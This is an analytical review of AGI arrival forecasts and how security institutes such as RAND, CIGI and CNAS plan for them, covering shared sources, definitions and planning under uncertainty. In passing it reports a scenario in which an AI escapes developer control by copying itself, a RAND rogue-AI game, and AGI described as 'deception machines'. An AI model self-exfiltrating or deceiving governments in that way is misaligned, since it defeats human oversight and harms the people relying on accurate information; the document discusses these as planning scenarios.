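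The Federation of American Scientists' *January 2026 AGI Global Risk* (2026) describes a discussion whose participants took a position somewhere between CIGI's and CNAS's. Their estimates of AGI's timing varied widely, but several pointed out that expert forecasts had shortened, a trend that is easier to agree on than a specific year. The group treated this trend as a reason to plan early.

### Scenarios in which the pace itself varies

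Before it worked with RAND, the Centre for Future Generations took a different approach in *The future of AI*, writing five scenarios in which AI progresses at different speeds so that policymakers could test a plan against each. Each scenario has two endings and runs period by period from mid-2025, in some cases to 2032.

In Plateau, AI runs short of good data and improves less and less. In one ending, there is talk of an "AI winter", in which investors lose interest but people keep using existing tools. In Big AI, a few American companies are in control, and agents work like capable interns by the end of 2027. In Diplomacy, an AI escapes its developer's control by copying itself in late 2027, and governments cooperate to slow AI development. In Arms Race, the United States and China run secret national projects, and by 2028 Chinese leaders fear that the United States could have superhuman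 AI before 2029.

In Take-off, the fastest scenario, a company claims to have reached AGI before the end of 2027, although experts disagree about whether it has. Its Chinese rival releases superintelligent agents in January 2029. The AGI date is close to the one in *AI 2027*, but superintelligence arrives about a year later than it does there.

The Centre for Future Generations built its scenarios by morphological analysis, a method in which planners list the main uncertainties and combine their possible outcomes. The researchers began with 25 factors and cut them to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can at least triple the speed of the whole AI research process. These questions have 512 possible combinations of answers. The researchers discarded those that seemed inconsistent, implausible or unhelpful to policymakers, and grouped the rest into about ten storylines. They considered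 assigning likelihoods but decided against it because they wanted readers to take each scenario seriously.

The numbers behind the scenarios may be a better guide to what the researchers expected. To track how far AI could automate AI research, they used RE-Bench, a METR test on which a score of 1 equals a strong reference solution. The best score in 2024 was 0.75. The median Metaculus forecast for the end of 2025 was 1.21, and the Centre for Future Generations gave that score to Take-off, its fastest scenario. On this measure, Take-off started at the median forecast, although officials might assume it lies at the far edge of what forecasters expected.

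Events since then have been closer to Take-off than to Plateau. In Take-off, AI makes overall progress 1.5 times as fast by mid-2026, and in November 2026 Lifland and colleagues estimated a 1.7-fold speed-up at Anthropic. In Plateau, progress has largely flattened by late 2026. An official who prepared equally for all five scenarios in 2025 would now have good reason to prepare more for some than for others.

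| Institute and work | Date of work | Horizon stated | Kind of date | Evidence cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND and the Centre for Future Generations: Negele and colleagues | December 2025 | 2030 to 2040, "or potentially earlier" | Plausible window, with no probability | Surveys, Metaculus, Samotsvety, Epoch AI, METR; limits on data, computing, energy and algorithms |
| CIGI: Cass-Beggs and da Mota | Workshop March 2025; report 2026 | Possible within five years, perhaps in one to two | Possibility to plan for; 2030 is stipulated | Metaculus, Toner, METR, company leaders |
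| SCSP: Special Competitive Studies Project | January 2025 | "Next level of AGI" in 2025 | Expectation taken from others | Altman; Bajraktari |
| CNAS | August 2026 | No judgment on "whether or when" | AGI stipulated, with no year | AI's steady progress; forecasts in general |
| Centre for Future Generations | Finished April 2025 | From an AI winter to an AGI claim in late 2027 | Stipulated, with no likelihoods | Epoch AI, Metaculus, METR's RE-Bench, *AI 2027* |

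### The same sources again

Three of the five entries in the table cite both Metaculus and METR. The RAND study, the CIGI report and the SCSP memo include statements by Altman. For their claims about company leaders, Cass-Beggs and da Mota cite Altman, the television channel CNBC and the journalist Alex Kantrowitz. Negele and colleagues also list all three.

Some of the evidence comes directly from AI-safety forecasters. Negele and colleagues rely partly on the compute forecast from *AI 2027* to argue that the supply of chips can keep up with demand. The Centre for Future Generations uses the same forecast as a guide to the largest training run feasible each year. Lifland is one of the three founders of Samotsvety, which appears in both of the reviews behind the RAND window, so that window is not fully independent of Lifland's own dates.

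The people overlap as well. The Centre for Future Generations thanks Kokotajlo, Lifland, Jeff Alstott of RAND and the CIGI report's two authors for advice on its scenarios. The AI Futures Project's *About Us* lists Daan Juijn, who helped write those scenarios and was joint lead author of the RAND study, among the people who read drafts of *AI 2027*. It also lists Toner, whose collection of predictions CIGI cites. These people may not all agree. Gary Marcus, one of the best-known sceptics of rapid AI progress, is on the same list, and the Centre for Future Generations says that its advisers don't necessarily endorse the scenarios. But an error common to this group could appear in several of its publications without anyone noticing.

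The METR trend is a partial exception. In a discussion of *AI 2027*, the scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, one co-author said that they had formed their views before METR published its graph, so the graph "wasn't causally relevant to our timelines". Security researchers who relied on METR in 2025 were therefore using evidence that hadn't produced the dates in *AI 2027*. This is less true of later forecasts, because Kokotajlo's group built its next model around METR's time horizons.

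### The same donors

RAND's AGI centre also shares donors with AI-safety organisations. In their report on the rogue-AI game, Smith and colleagues list gifts made or recommended by funders including Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Longview and Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who has long funded AI-safety work. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* puts 2025 spending on AI safety at $400 million for Coefficient Giving and $60 million for Longview.

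Another part of RAND, its Technology and Security Policy Center, has received similar support. According to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation Technology and Security Policy Center*, the foundation gave RAND $6 million under its programme on potential risks from advanced AI, and RAND's president passed the money to that centre. Coefficient Giving is also a major funder of Epoch AI, whose research supports much of the RAND study's chapter on timing. Epoch AI's *Support Us* lists general grants from Coefficient Giving of $8.5 million in April 2025 and $22.7 million in October 2026.

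RAND says that its "donors and grantors have no influence over research findings or recommendations", and repeats this on the AGI centre's page. RAND as a whole doesn't depend on these donors. RAND's *How We're Funded* shows revenue of about $470 million in the 2025 financial year. Just under a fifth came from contributions and foundations, for research on every subject, and most of the rest came from the US government. Researchers at a different RAND centre from the one that runs the AGI games wrote the Europe study, so the AGI centre's list of donors doesn't show who paid for the 2030–2040 window.

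The dates give little sign that donors have paid for a particular conclusion. The AGI centre has published scenarios with no year at all, which would be strange if its funders had wanted an early one. Donors are more likely to affect which questions researchers ask, because people who worry about AGI fund work on it, and that work naturally starts from the premise that AGI is worth worrying about.

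### How much does agreement add?

RAND, CIGI and the AI Futures Project all consider AGI possible by the early 2030s, but their agreement is weaker evidence if they rely on the same sources. Suppose five institutes each estimate the date, and each is typically wrong by ten years. If their errors are unrelated, they will partly cancel, and the average of the five will typically be wrong by about 4.5 years (ten divided by the square root of five). But if four-fifths of the variance in each institute's error comes from sources they all use, averaging can't remove that part, and the average will typically be wrong by about 9.2 years, which is only slightly better than a single estimate.

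The four-fifths figure is invented, and nobody has measured the real one. The security researchers also did more than copy the forecasters. Negele and colleagues looked for bottlenecks that the forecasters might have missed and found none, which is some evidence for the forecasts, even though the search drew on Epoch AI and *AI 2027*.

The minister could instead give more weight to the people furthest from AI-safety forecasting. Among the groups whose forecasts Negele and colleagues reviewed, these are probably the superforecasters and the wider body of AI researchers. Both gave later dates than Metaculus or Samotsvety. But the superforecasters answered in 2022 and the researchers in 2023, before reasoning models existed or AI could do a day's work unaided. New surveys of both groups would be more useful than another report that cites Metaculus and METR.

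## How much of the gap comes from different definitions of AGI?

The AI Futures Project, the most prominent group forecasting early dates for AGI, defines it more strictly than Negele and colleagues do. It requires an AI to equal top experts at virtually every cognitive task, while they require only parity with humans at most economically useful cognitive work. If both groups used the easier definition, the AI Futures Project's date would move earlier and the gap would widen.

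Different definitions can explain part of the gap only when a forecaster's date is for something short of AGI, as several of the best-known dates are. Aschenbrenner's 2027 date was for an automated AI researcher, and the 2027 date that Lifland and colleagues gave in November 2026 was for the Superhuman AI Researcher.

### From one job to every task

The table lists the main milestones roughly from easiest to hardest.

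| Milestone | Used by | Work covered | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | AI Futures Project | Coding at a leading AI company | The company would rather lose all its human software engineers than its coding AI |
| Automated AI researcher | Aschenbrenner | AI research | Does an AI researcher's job |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Lifland and colleagues | AI research | More valuable than a team of the world's best researchers working without AI |
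| AGI | Negele and colleagues | Most economically useful cognitive work | Matches or exceeds humans |
| AGI | AI Futures Project | Virtually all cognitive tasks | At least as good as top human experts |
| AGI | Pavel and colleagues | Any intellectual task that humans can perform | Able to perform it |

Some of this order is a matter of logic, since an AI that outdoes the world's best AI researchers can presumably also do an ordinary researcher's job. But there is no logical reason why AI researchers must be easier to replace than accountants. An AI might be superb at research, where a computer can check much of the work, and still be poor at ordinary business. Negele and colleagues give a mild example from 2025, when Claude could sometimes do hours of work that would challenge a junior software engineer but couldn't reliably run a small vending-machine business.

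The last two rows could also go in either order. An AI that could do every intellectual job to a middling standard, such as writing a passable novel, legal brief or engineering design, might count as AGI for Pavel and colleagues but not for the AI Futures Project. The AI Futures Project might count an AI that beat the experts at everything except designing machinery, while Pavel and colleagues might not, because the word "any" in their definition allows no exceptions. They probably wouldn't insist on this. They explain in a footnote that their report is about the impact of "very capable AI or AGI" rather than the definition, and most of their eight futures would be just as alarming if the AI had a few gaps in its abilities.

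### Tasks by 2047, jobs by 2116

The one survey that Pavel and colleagues cite on timing shows how much a change of wording can move a date. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The survey asked 1,714 of them about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

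"Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI" reports forecasts from 774 respondents for the "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast gave a 10% chance of this by 2037 and a 50% chance not until 2116.

These answers are very hard to reconcile. Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every job. Full automation should therefore come no later than high-level machine intelligence, yet respondents put it 69 years later. The 2016 and 2022 surveys also found gaps, of 75 and 104 years, so this wasn't a fluke of one year's sample.

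Grace and colleagues say they don't know the cause but suggest several possibilities. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then thought of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Picturing the automation of a job like surgery may have made full automation seem more distant. Respondents may also have thought of physical work only when they read about occupations. Or they may have given the year when employers would replace people, although both questions told them to consider feasibility and ignore adoption.

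If the two phrases describe nearly the same event, most of the 69-year difference is a framing effect, meaning that the wording changed the answer without changing what the question was about. It would be a mistake to treat the 69 years as the time between two events, and to conclude that a shared definition could close a gap that large.

The task question produced two very different dates with the same definition, depending on how it was asked. Half the respondents named the years by which they gave the milestone a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. The other half gave its probability at fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years away. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years, by 2040, and the second group's implied a 50% chance within 34 years, by 2057. The familiar 2047 estimate combines the two sets of answers with equal weight, because nobody knows which is more accurate.

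Pavel and colleagues quote the 50% chance by 2047 but not the 10% chance by 2027. Leaving out the 10% could make AI researchers seem more dismissive of the early forecasts than they were. Read literally, the milestone they were asked about is harder than RAND's own definition of AGI, because it includes physical work and requires machines to be cheaper than people. If their answers were consistent, they would have given RAND's version of AGI at least a 10% chance by 2027, but the question about occupations gives some reason to doubt that consistency. The 10% is an average of many people's curves, so it could mean that most respondents saw a small chance by 2027, or that a few thought it very likely and the rest ruled it out.

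The survey also casts doubt on the order of the milestones in the table. When Grace and colleagues asked for a job that would be among the last to become fully automatable, the most common answers were computer and mathematical occupations (91 mentions), followed by the sciences (77), while healthcare had 56. The AI Futures Project, by contrast, expects coding and AI research to be automated first. Someone who thought AI research would be among the last jobs automated would put Aschenbrenner's automated researcher near the bottom of the table, and would probably find his 2027 date much less plausible than an equally early date for AI that can do most office work.

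Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published a journal version of the paper in October 2025, but it relies on the 2022 and 2023 surveys. They note that Metaculus's median for AGI fell from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. AI researchers have probably moved their dates earlier too, since their median for high-level machine intelligence had already moved 13 years earlier between those two surveys.

### One forecaster's dates for several milestones

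A better way to measure the effect of definitions is to compare one person's dates for different milestones, since a careful forecaster will try to keep them consistent. In January 2026, the median date for AGI was later than the median date for the Automated Coder by about a year in Kokotajlo's forecast and by almost three years in Lifland's.

In August, Kokotajlo's median date for AI surpassing the world's best AI researchers was about 13 months after his median date for AI automating a company's programmers. According to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog, he gave AGI only a 23% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, though he thought AI would probably have automated coding by then.

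The time between milestones is also a forecast, and it can change while the definitions stay the same. In April 2025, Lifland got his AGI date by adding a year to his date for the superhuman coder. Nine months later, he put AGI about three years after the Automated Coder, a slightly easier milestone than the superhuman coder.

According to the AI Futures Project, Lifland's estimate of this step is shorter than the one from the group's model because the model leaves out AI's help in designing and making chips and in the wider economy. Halstead made a similar correction by randomly limiting the step in each simulation to two years, five years or ten years, or setting no limit. In a quarter of his simulations, he also set a minimum of six months, in case real research has bottlenecks that the model lacks. Even within a small group, the effect of changing the definition depends on how fast each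 person thinks AI will improve after it can code.

These medians allow an estimate of how much of the gap would close if everyone dated the same milestone. The next table shows the distance from each date to January 2035, the middle of Negele and colleagues' window. They never called 2035 their best guess, so it is only a convenient reference point. The April dates for AGI are approximate.

| Forecaster, 2026 | Automated Coder | AGI | Years from Automated Coder to 2035 | Years from AGI to 2035 |
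|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, January | Late 2029 | December 2030 | About 5 | About 4 |
| Lifland, January | Early 2032 | January 2035 | About 3 | 0 |
| Kokotajlo, April | Mid-2028 | About mid-2029 | About 6.5 | About 5.5 |
| Lifland, April | Mid-2030 | About mid-2033 | About 4.5 | About 1.5 |

The January rows make the fairest comparison, because the study by Negele and colleagues had come out only the month before. In those rows, the gap between Kokotajlo's date for the Automated Coder and the middle of the window is about five years. Using his date for AGI instead reduces the gap by one year, and the same change eliminates the gap for Lifland.

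Even these figures overstate the effect of definitions. AI could do "most economically useful cognitive work" before it matched top experts at virtually everything, so each forecaster's date for the European study's milestone should fall somewhat before his date for AGI. In January, then, definitions explained at most about a fifth of the gap between Kokotajlo's date and the middle of the window. They might have explained most of the gap for Lifland, whose date was much closer to the middle.

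By November, different definitions of AGI explained very little of the gap for anyone in the group. If the Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in mid-2027 and AGI at the start of 2028, in line with the latest forecasts by Lifland and colleagues, the middle of the window is seven and a half years after the first milestone and seven years after the second. Changing the milestone therefore removes only half a year from the gap. Even the start of the window is two years after AGI. Nearly all of the remaining gap comes from what the forecasters concluded from the evidence of 2026, which Negele and colleagues didn't have.

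Definitions have less effect on the date when AI improves quickly, because the milestones fall closer together. In a December 2025 post, the AI Futures Project used revenue as one rough way to forecast AGI. It put the annual revenue of frontier AI companies at about $20 billion, growing about 4.1-fold a year, and calculated that it would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031. It admitted that nobody knows what revenue would count as AGI, but if the right figure were $10 trillion, the date would be only about 20 months earlier. If revenue grew by 50% a year instead, the same change in threshold would move the date by nearly six years. The definition therefore matters more to people who expect slow progress than to those who expect AI to speed up its own development, for whom it may change the date by only months.

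### Disagreements that survive a shared definition

In August, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for the Automated Coder were 26 months apart, although they used the same definition. That is about twice the gap Kokotajlo had forecast in January between the Automated Coder and AGI. The 2023 survey also used a single definition of high-level machine intelligence, yet AI researchers who had taken their first degree in Asia expected it 11 years earlier than the rest.

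Clear definitions haven't made forecasts accurate either. Respondents to the same survey gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, by 2050, 27 years after the survey. AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, in November 2026. Mathematicians largely agree about what counts as a proof, so the vagueness of "AGI" can't explain an error of that size.

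Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found the same bias when he compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months typically took six to 18. Todd counts his own March 2025 forecasts among those that were too slow. His results are a reason to give less weight to the late AGI dates from superforecasters and AI researchers, whichever definition they used, though being right about 18 months of progress doesn't guarantee being right about AGI.

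AI has also passed some of the tests that people once associated with general intelligence. Negele and colleagues report that by late 2025, models had achieved gold-medal scores at the International Mathematics Olympiad and had beaten human doctors on certain diagnostic benchmarks. If the frontier models of early 2026 already count as AGI, as the piece in *Nature* argued, both 2027 and the 2030s are too late as arrival dates. But an official who accepted that definition would still need separate forecasts of when AI will be able to run a company's research and when it will be able to plan a military campaign.

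How quickly people will put AI to use is a separate question from what it can do. Negele and colleagues warn against inferring AI's abilities from how widely businesses have adopted it. The reverse inference is just as risky. Readers of Astral Codex Ten quote Scott Alexander as defining AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and giving it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027. By one reader's account, he also puts the chance that AI will be doing half of such jobs within ten years of AGI's arrival at 50%. Together, these estimates imply only about one chance in eight that AGI arrives by 2027 and AI is doing half of knowledge work by 2037, and much of that change could come near the end of those ten years. They are weak support for the reader's conclusion that Alexander should be willing to bet on employment starting to collapse in 2027 or 2028.

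Armed forces may take even longer than businesses to adopt AI, since they have to buy new systems, test them and learn to trust them. Two defence planners could therefore agree on what AGI is and that it will arrive in 2028, yet disagree by ten years about when it will change the balance of power. They might agree more closely about when AI could enable a cyberattack or an engineered virus, because an attacker needs only one capable enough AI and doesn't have to wait for anyone else to adopt it.

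## Do undated scenarios hedge across dates or avoid committing?

When an AGI plan gives no arrival date, readers can't easily tell whether its authors prepared for several dates or never thought about the question. Hedging means planning explicitly for both early and late arrival and telling officials what to do differently in each case. A plan that gives no year and offers the same advice for 2028 and 2045 doesn't hedge, though the advice may still be good.

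None of the main security documents fully hedges across dates. Several hedge partly, and the most thorough of these covers different kinds of AI rather than different years. Security researchers have a serious argument for leaving the date out, and it is stronger than the usual one that nobody can predict the future.

### Planning without odds

The argument starts from the forecasters' own record. Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2027 to the end of 2030 and then, it seems, back to 2027, in less than two years. A ministry that tied its budget to his forecasts would have postponed its programmes in 2025 and rushed to restart them in 2026. If well-informed people change their minds this much, an official might reasonably want a plan that depends on the date as little as possible.

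Planners call this approach decision-making under deep uncertainty. Ordinarily, they multiply the value of each of a plan's possible outcomes by its probability, add up the results and choose the plan with the highest total. When they don't trust any probabilities, they look for a plan that does tolerably well in every future they can't rule out. One common rule is to minimize the greatest possible regret, which is how much worse a plan does in a given future than the best plan for that future.

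The table gives invented figures for the total cost of three plans, including both the money spent on preparation and the damage from AGI.

| Plan | AGI arrives in 2028 | AGI arrives in 2036 | AGI never arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash programme | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Gradual programme | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Wait and see | 12 | 5 | 0 |

The crash programme's greatest regret is 5 units, if AGI never arrives. Waiting has a greatest regret of 7 units, if AGI arrives in 2028. The gradual programme is never more than 3 units worse than the best plan, so the rule selects it without requiring an estimate of how likely AGI is in 2028.

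But the rule still depends on someone deciding which dates belong in the table. If 2028 is left out, the greatest regret from waiting falls to 2, and waiting becomes the best plan. This decision takes only a rough judgment about which dates are too implausible to plan for. That is an advantage, because people who can't agree on whether the chance of AGI by 2028 is 10% or 40% may still agree that it isn't zero. Since the choice of dates can change the best plan, planners have good reason to write down the earliest and latest dates they considered.

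Assumption-based planning, the RAND method that Pavel and colleagues adapted for their eight futures, also works without probabilities. For each assumption whose failure would make a plan fail, planners name signposts, observable events that would show the assumption failing. They also look for "shaping actions" to help keep the assumption true and "hedging actions" to prepare for its failure.

An army can plan for advances in AI without forecasting when AGI will arrive. Suppose it expects to finish replacing its old logistics software in 2033. It is assuming that no AI will be able to break into the old software unaided before then. If an AI did so in a test, that would be a signpost. The army could shape the outcome by persuading AI companies to restrict access to their best hacking models, and it could hedge by practising how to supply its troops without the network.

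Yet the assumption includes a date, because the army needs its old software to stay safe until 2033. A thorough planner would therefore write that the plan fails if sufficiently capable AI arrives earlier. Pavel and colleagues applied the method to the future of nations rather than to a plan with a completion date, which may be why their scenarios have no year.

### RAND's advice for any date

RAND researchers Chorev and Predd (2025) use history to make a similar case in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, an essay for *Foreign Affairs*. They point out that events often determine a president's priorities. George W. Bush planned to reduce America's commitments abroad before the September 11 attacks, and Barack Obama was trying to leave the Middle East when revolutions broke out across the Arab world. Policymakers could see many of the underlying trends but mostly hadn't planned for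 the hardest problems those trends might cause. Chorev and Predd expect AI to be even more disruptive, and want leaders to be ready to adapt whether they are bullish or bearish about it.

They do give a loose horizon. They think events could force leaders to respond "this decade, if not during this presidential term", which means by about 2029 or 2030. This is a possibility rather than a forecast, but their argument needs it, because an official who was certain that nothing dramatic would happen before 2040 would have little reason to prepare during this presidential term.

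Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, look for goals that people with different views of AI could share. They argue that humanity needs a way of living alongside AI in which people keep meaningful agency, and a global security architecture stable enough for people to build it. Yuan (2026) uses the same title for a short introduction to a Chinese version of the paper for Fudan University, and emphasizes the paper's concern with "optionality", or keeping choices open. The United States and China disagree about much, but neither wants to lose the ability to determine its own future.

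Those goals make sense whenever AGI arrives, but countries might need many years to build a new security architecture. The title of a recent post listed in RAND's *Research and Commentary* warns that nuclear strategy had time to adapt and that this "won't hold for AGI". The United States and its rivals may therefore need to start building the architecture in advance. If AGI is coming in 2027, that approach would probably be too slow, and officials would do better to work on a few emergency agreements.

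Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also draw on the Cold War. They worry that countries will race for AGI in the belief that the winner will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient, so that an attack on it would achieve less, and to develop ways of countering an enemy's AI-enabled forces. The strategy does not try to win the race or slow it down. Its priority is to avoid disaster on the path to AGI, "regardless of the course it takes".

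This proposal probably depends less on the date than RAND's others, because a country that can withstand its rival's breakthrough has less need to know when it will come. But the date would still affect what officials do first. A company can add guards and backup power to a data centre within months, while moving much of the world's advanced chipmaking out of Taiwan would take many years. Moving chipmaking could be the most valuable project if AGI arrives in 2036, but it would contribute almost nothing if AGI arrives in 2027.

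RAND does hedge across technical routes to AGI. Another post on the same page, *Hedging Our Bets, Revisited*, examines how American AI would fare if future breakthroughs came from something other than ever-larger language models. Someone could hedge across dates in a similar way.

### Is the date the wrong question?

Some security experts think officials should stop asking when AGI will arrive. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) describes a September 2025 discussion at the US Capitol among about 80 people, including two members of Congress and experts from RAND. Some participants warned against basing policy on any single forecast, because past forecasts had been unreliable and people kept changing the definition of AGI.

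Participants also defined AGI differently, so they would not all have been forecasting the same thing. One speaker described it as the equivalent of millions of programmers, limited only by the available computing power. Another saw such systems mainly as "deception machines", able to keep governments and armies permanently confused about what was true. A third defined AGI by its ability to speed up AI research. Participants expected these abilities to emerge unevenly, and many of the risks to grow gradually with them. They therefore wanted the government to watch for particular abilities, such as automating much of research and development or working for long periods without supervision.

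This is a good argument against using one date for everything, but it means an official needs more dates, because each of those abilities will arrive at its own time. Someone responsible for biodefence would still like to know whether it will be one year or eight before AI can guide an amateur through making a weapon.

The participants broadly agreed that uncertainty itself strengthens the case for planning early, but whether it does depends on what an official believed before. An official who was sure that AGI would arrive in 2045 has a reason to prepare sooner once she becomes less sure. If she was sure it would arrive in 2027, becoming less sure is a reason to shift spending from emergency measures to slower ones.

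Much of the discussion was about "no-regrets" measures that would be useful on any timeline. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that the government learn to test advanced AI for itself, run war games, set up secure channels for AI companies to report incidents, and consult allies. Most of these would be worthwhile even if AI stopped improving. Another proposal, a permanent coordination hub modelled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center, fits the label less well because it would need staff and money every year, and a government that expected AGI in 2045 could reasonably put it off.

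Two commentaries from CNAS, the Washington think tank, leave out the date for very different reasons. The Center Square's *Stop Obsessing Over AGI* (July 2025) calls AGI an "arbitrary term" and praises the White House for leaving it out of its AI plan. It suggests that talk of imminent AGI mainly brings AI companies more users, data and revenue, and that policymakers should concentrate on how people deploy and adopt AI. The Dispatch's *Look Before We Leap on Artificial Intelligence* (December 2025) starts from much the same confusion over definitions, but argues that policymakers should take precautions against the worst outcomes "before it is too late" because nobody knows whether people could control AGI or survive it.

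An official who followed the July commentary would have no plan for AGI, so she would in effect be betting on a late date rather than hedging. That would work out well if AGI were far away and badly if Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027. The December commentary is more cautious, but to act before it is too late, an official needs some idea of when that would be.

### A programme that takes three years

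Suppose a government can protect its power grid against AI with a programme that costs 3 units and takes three years. The programme will avert a loss of 10 units if AGI arrives in year five, and will be useless otherwise. If the chance of AGI in year five is 40%, the programme is worth 4 units on average, more than it costs, so the government should start now. If the chance is 10%, the programme is worth only 1 unit and can wait. The break-even chance is 30%, and an official who has read only undated scenarios can't tell whether the actual chance is higher or lower.

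Strictly speaking, she could wait two years even at 40%, because the work takes three. But she would gain nothing by waiting unless she expected to learn something, and she would have no time left for overruns.

At 10%, the main reason to wait is that she might learn more. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a warning sign will appear by the end of year two. If one appears, AGI has a 50% chance of arriving in year five. Otherwise, it won't arrive that year, so the overall probability is still 10%. If she starts only after a warning, she spends 3 units to avert an expected loss of 5, a net gain of 2. This happens 20% of the time, so her policy is worth 0.4 units on average. Starting immediately would lose 2 units on average, and never starting would gain nothing.

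Signposts can therefore serve many of the purposes of a forecast, which is the best reply to the claim that planners need one. But the warning has to come at least three years before AGI. In *AI 2027*, less than a year passes between the superhuman coder and superintelligence. If progress is anything like that fast, an official who waits for AI to automate coding will be far too late to protect the grid. To choose a useful signpost, she has to estimate how long before AGI it will appear, which is itself a forecast.

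The official can tell that a no-regret measure is worthwhile without estimating the odds of AGI, but she needs those odds to decide whether to fund it first. If a different programme also costs 3 units but prevents 4 units of damage from ordinary cyberattacks, it gains 1 unit whether AGI arrives in 2027 or never. However, a government with only 3 units to spend must choose between this programme and the AGI programme. At 40% odds of AGI in year five, each gains 1 unit on average. Above 40% the AGI programme gains more on average, and below 40% the no-regret measure does.

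The players in RAND's Two Moonshots game, whose advice depended on how much time they thought was left, faced the same difficulty. According to Predd, Chessen and Smith, players often wanted to help American AI companies with capital investment and looser energy regulations, and some suggested giving the companies access to sensitive or even classified data. A government could share data within weeks, but new power plants usually take years. Looser energy rules might have helped very little in a race against a fictional Chinese programme with a 12-month target, though they could be the most useful step in a ten-year race.

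RAND researchers have also treated timing as a factor in strategy. In *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. The country that develops AGI first receives one payoff, and the other receives a different one from using the technology later. When the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risk of hurrying, both are likely to accelerate, even if both would be better off slowing down together. When the risk looks larger, they may still race, but an agreement to slow down becomes more stable.

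Abraham and colleagues say that each country's strategy depends partly on its beliefs about AGI timelines, the risks, and the value of being first. In their basic game, AGI is certain to arrive and the countries choose only once, so the arrival year doesn't matter. They then add a version in which the countries make decisions over time. If beliefs about timing can change a country's strategy in RAND's model, they should presumably affect RAND's advice too.

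### Eight worlds and no years

*Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, reprinted by Kritik Bakış in 2026, is the most developed attempt to plan for several AI futures. Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman, a law student who had built AI systems for the government, wrote the essay for *Foreign Affairs*. They think most arguments about AI policy depend on hidden assumptions about which future is coming.

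Sullivan and Feldman make those assumptions explicit with three questions. Will AI accelerate towards superintelligence, or plateau for an extended period? Will rivals find breakthroughs easy or hard to copy? Is China racing to build the most advanced AI, or waiting to imitate it? Two possible answers to each question give eight possible worlds, and they describe what the United States should do in every one. Pavel and colleagues also had eight futures, but recommended no specific policies for each.

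Their advice on export controls differs so much between worlds that an official who mistook one for another could do real damage. If superintelligence is possible, hard to copy, and China is racing for it, they would tighten controls on chips as far as the government could enforce them, and might consider a new Manhattan Project. If AI plateaus and is easy to copy while China races, the same controls would help much less and, in extreme cases, might even slow the spread of American systems abroad. The government might then do better to release safe versions of those systems openly.

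Sullivan and Feldman want the government to choose the world it considers most likely as a base case and test every major policy against it. Officials should then hedge by asking which policies would also work in other worlds, which ones they could reverse, and which would do harm if the base case were wrong. Intelligence agencies would watch the pace of AI progress, the speed of copying and China's investments, and update the odds of each world. This is very close to what planners under deep uncertainty recommend, except that Sullivan and Feldman also want probabilities, which they don't supply themselves.

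Sullivan and Feldman don't give years for their scenarios. Their plateau is in effect a late case, since it would delay superintelligence for an extended period. But the opposite case covers everything from superintelligence next year to a steady acceleration that gets there in 2040. The original Manhattan Project took about three years, so a new one that began in 2027 might be decisive if superintelligence were due in 2032, but would still be hiring staff if it were due in 2028. They recognize that some futures leave time to build safety measures and public support while others "compress the timeline", but they don't offer separate plans for the two.

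Undated scenarios could easily include a conditional date. In *The AI Balance of Power*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign-policy institute, Segal writes that superintelligence could be three to five years away if AI performance keeps improving predictably with larger models, more data and more computing power. An official who disagrees with that timeline could still learn from it which trend to watch.

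### What Congress requires of the Pentagon

The US Congress has ordered the Pentagon to consider more than one date for AGI's arrival. The AGI section of the 2026 defence authorization act, which became law in December 2025, gave the defence secretary until 1 April 2026 to set up a committee of senior officials. The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead it (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")*, 2025).

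The committee must write a policy for AI more advanced than any that exists, including systems that "approach or achieve" AGI. It must also analyse the forecast path of technologies that could lead to AGI "across multiple time horizons", and do the same for the military AI of America's adversaries. Its report to Congress is due by 31 January 2027, and the Pentagon must publish the unclassified part. The committee's authority ends on 31 December 2027.

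The bill that Senator Mike Rounds introduced in July 2025 (U.S. Senate, 2025) called the committee the "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee". The final law replaced "Artificial General Intelligence" with "Artificial Intelligence Futures". The one-sentence description in the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) doesn't mention AGI, although the committee's duties still do.

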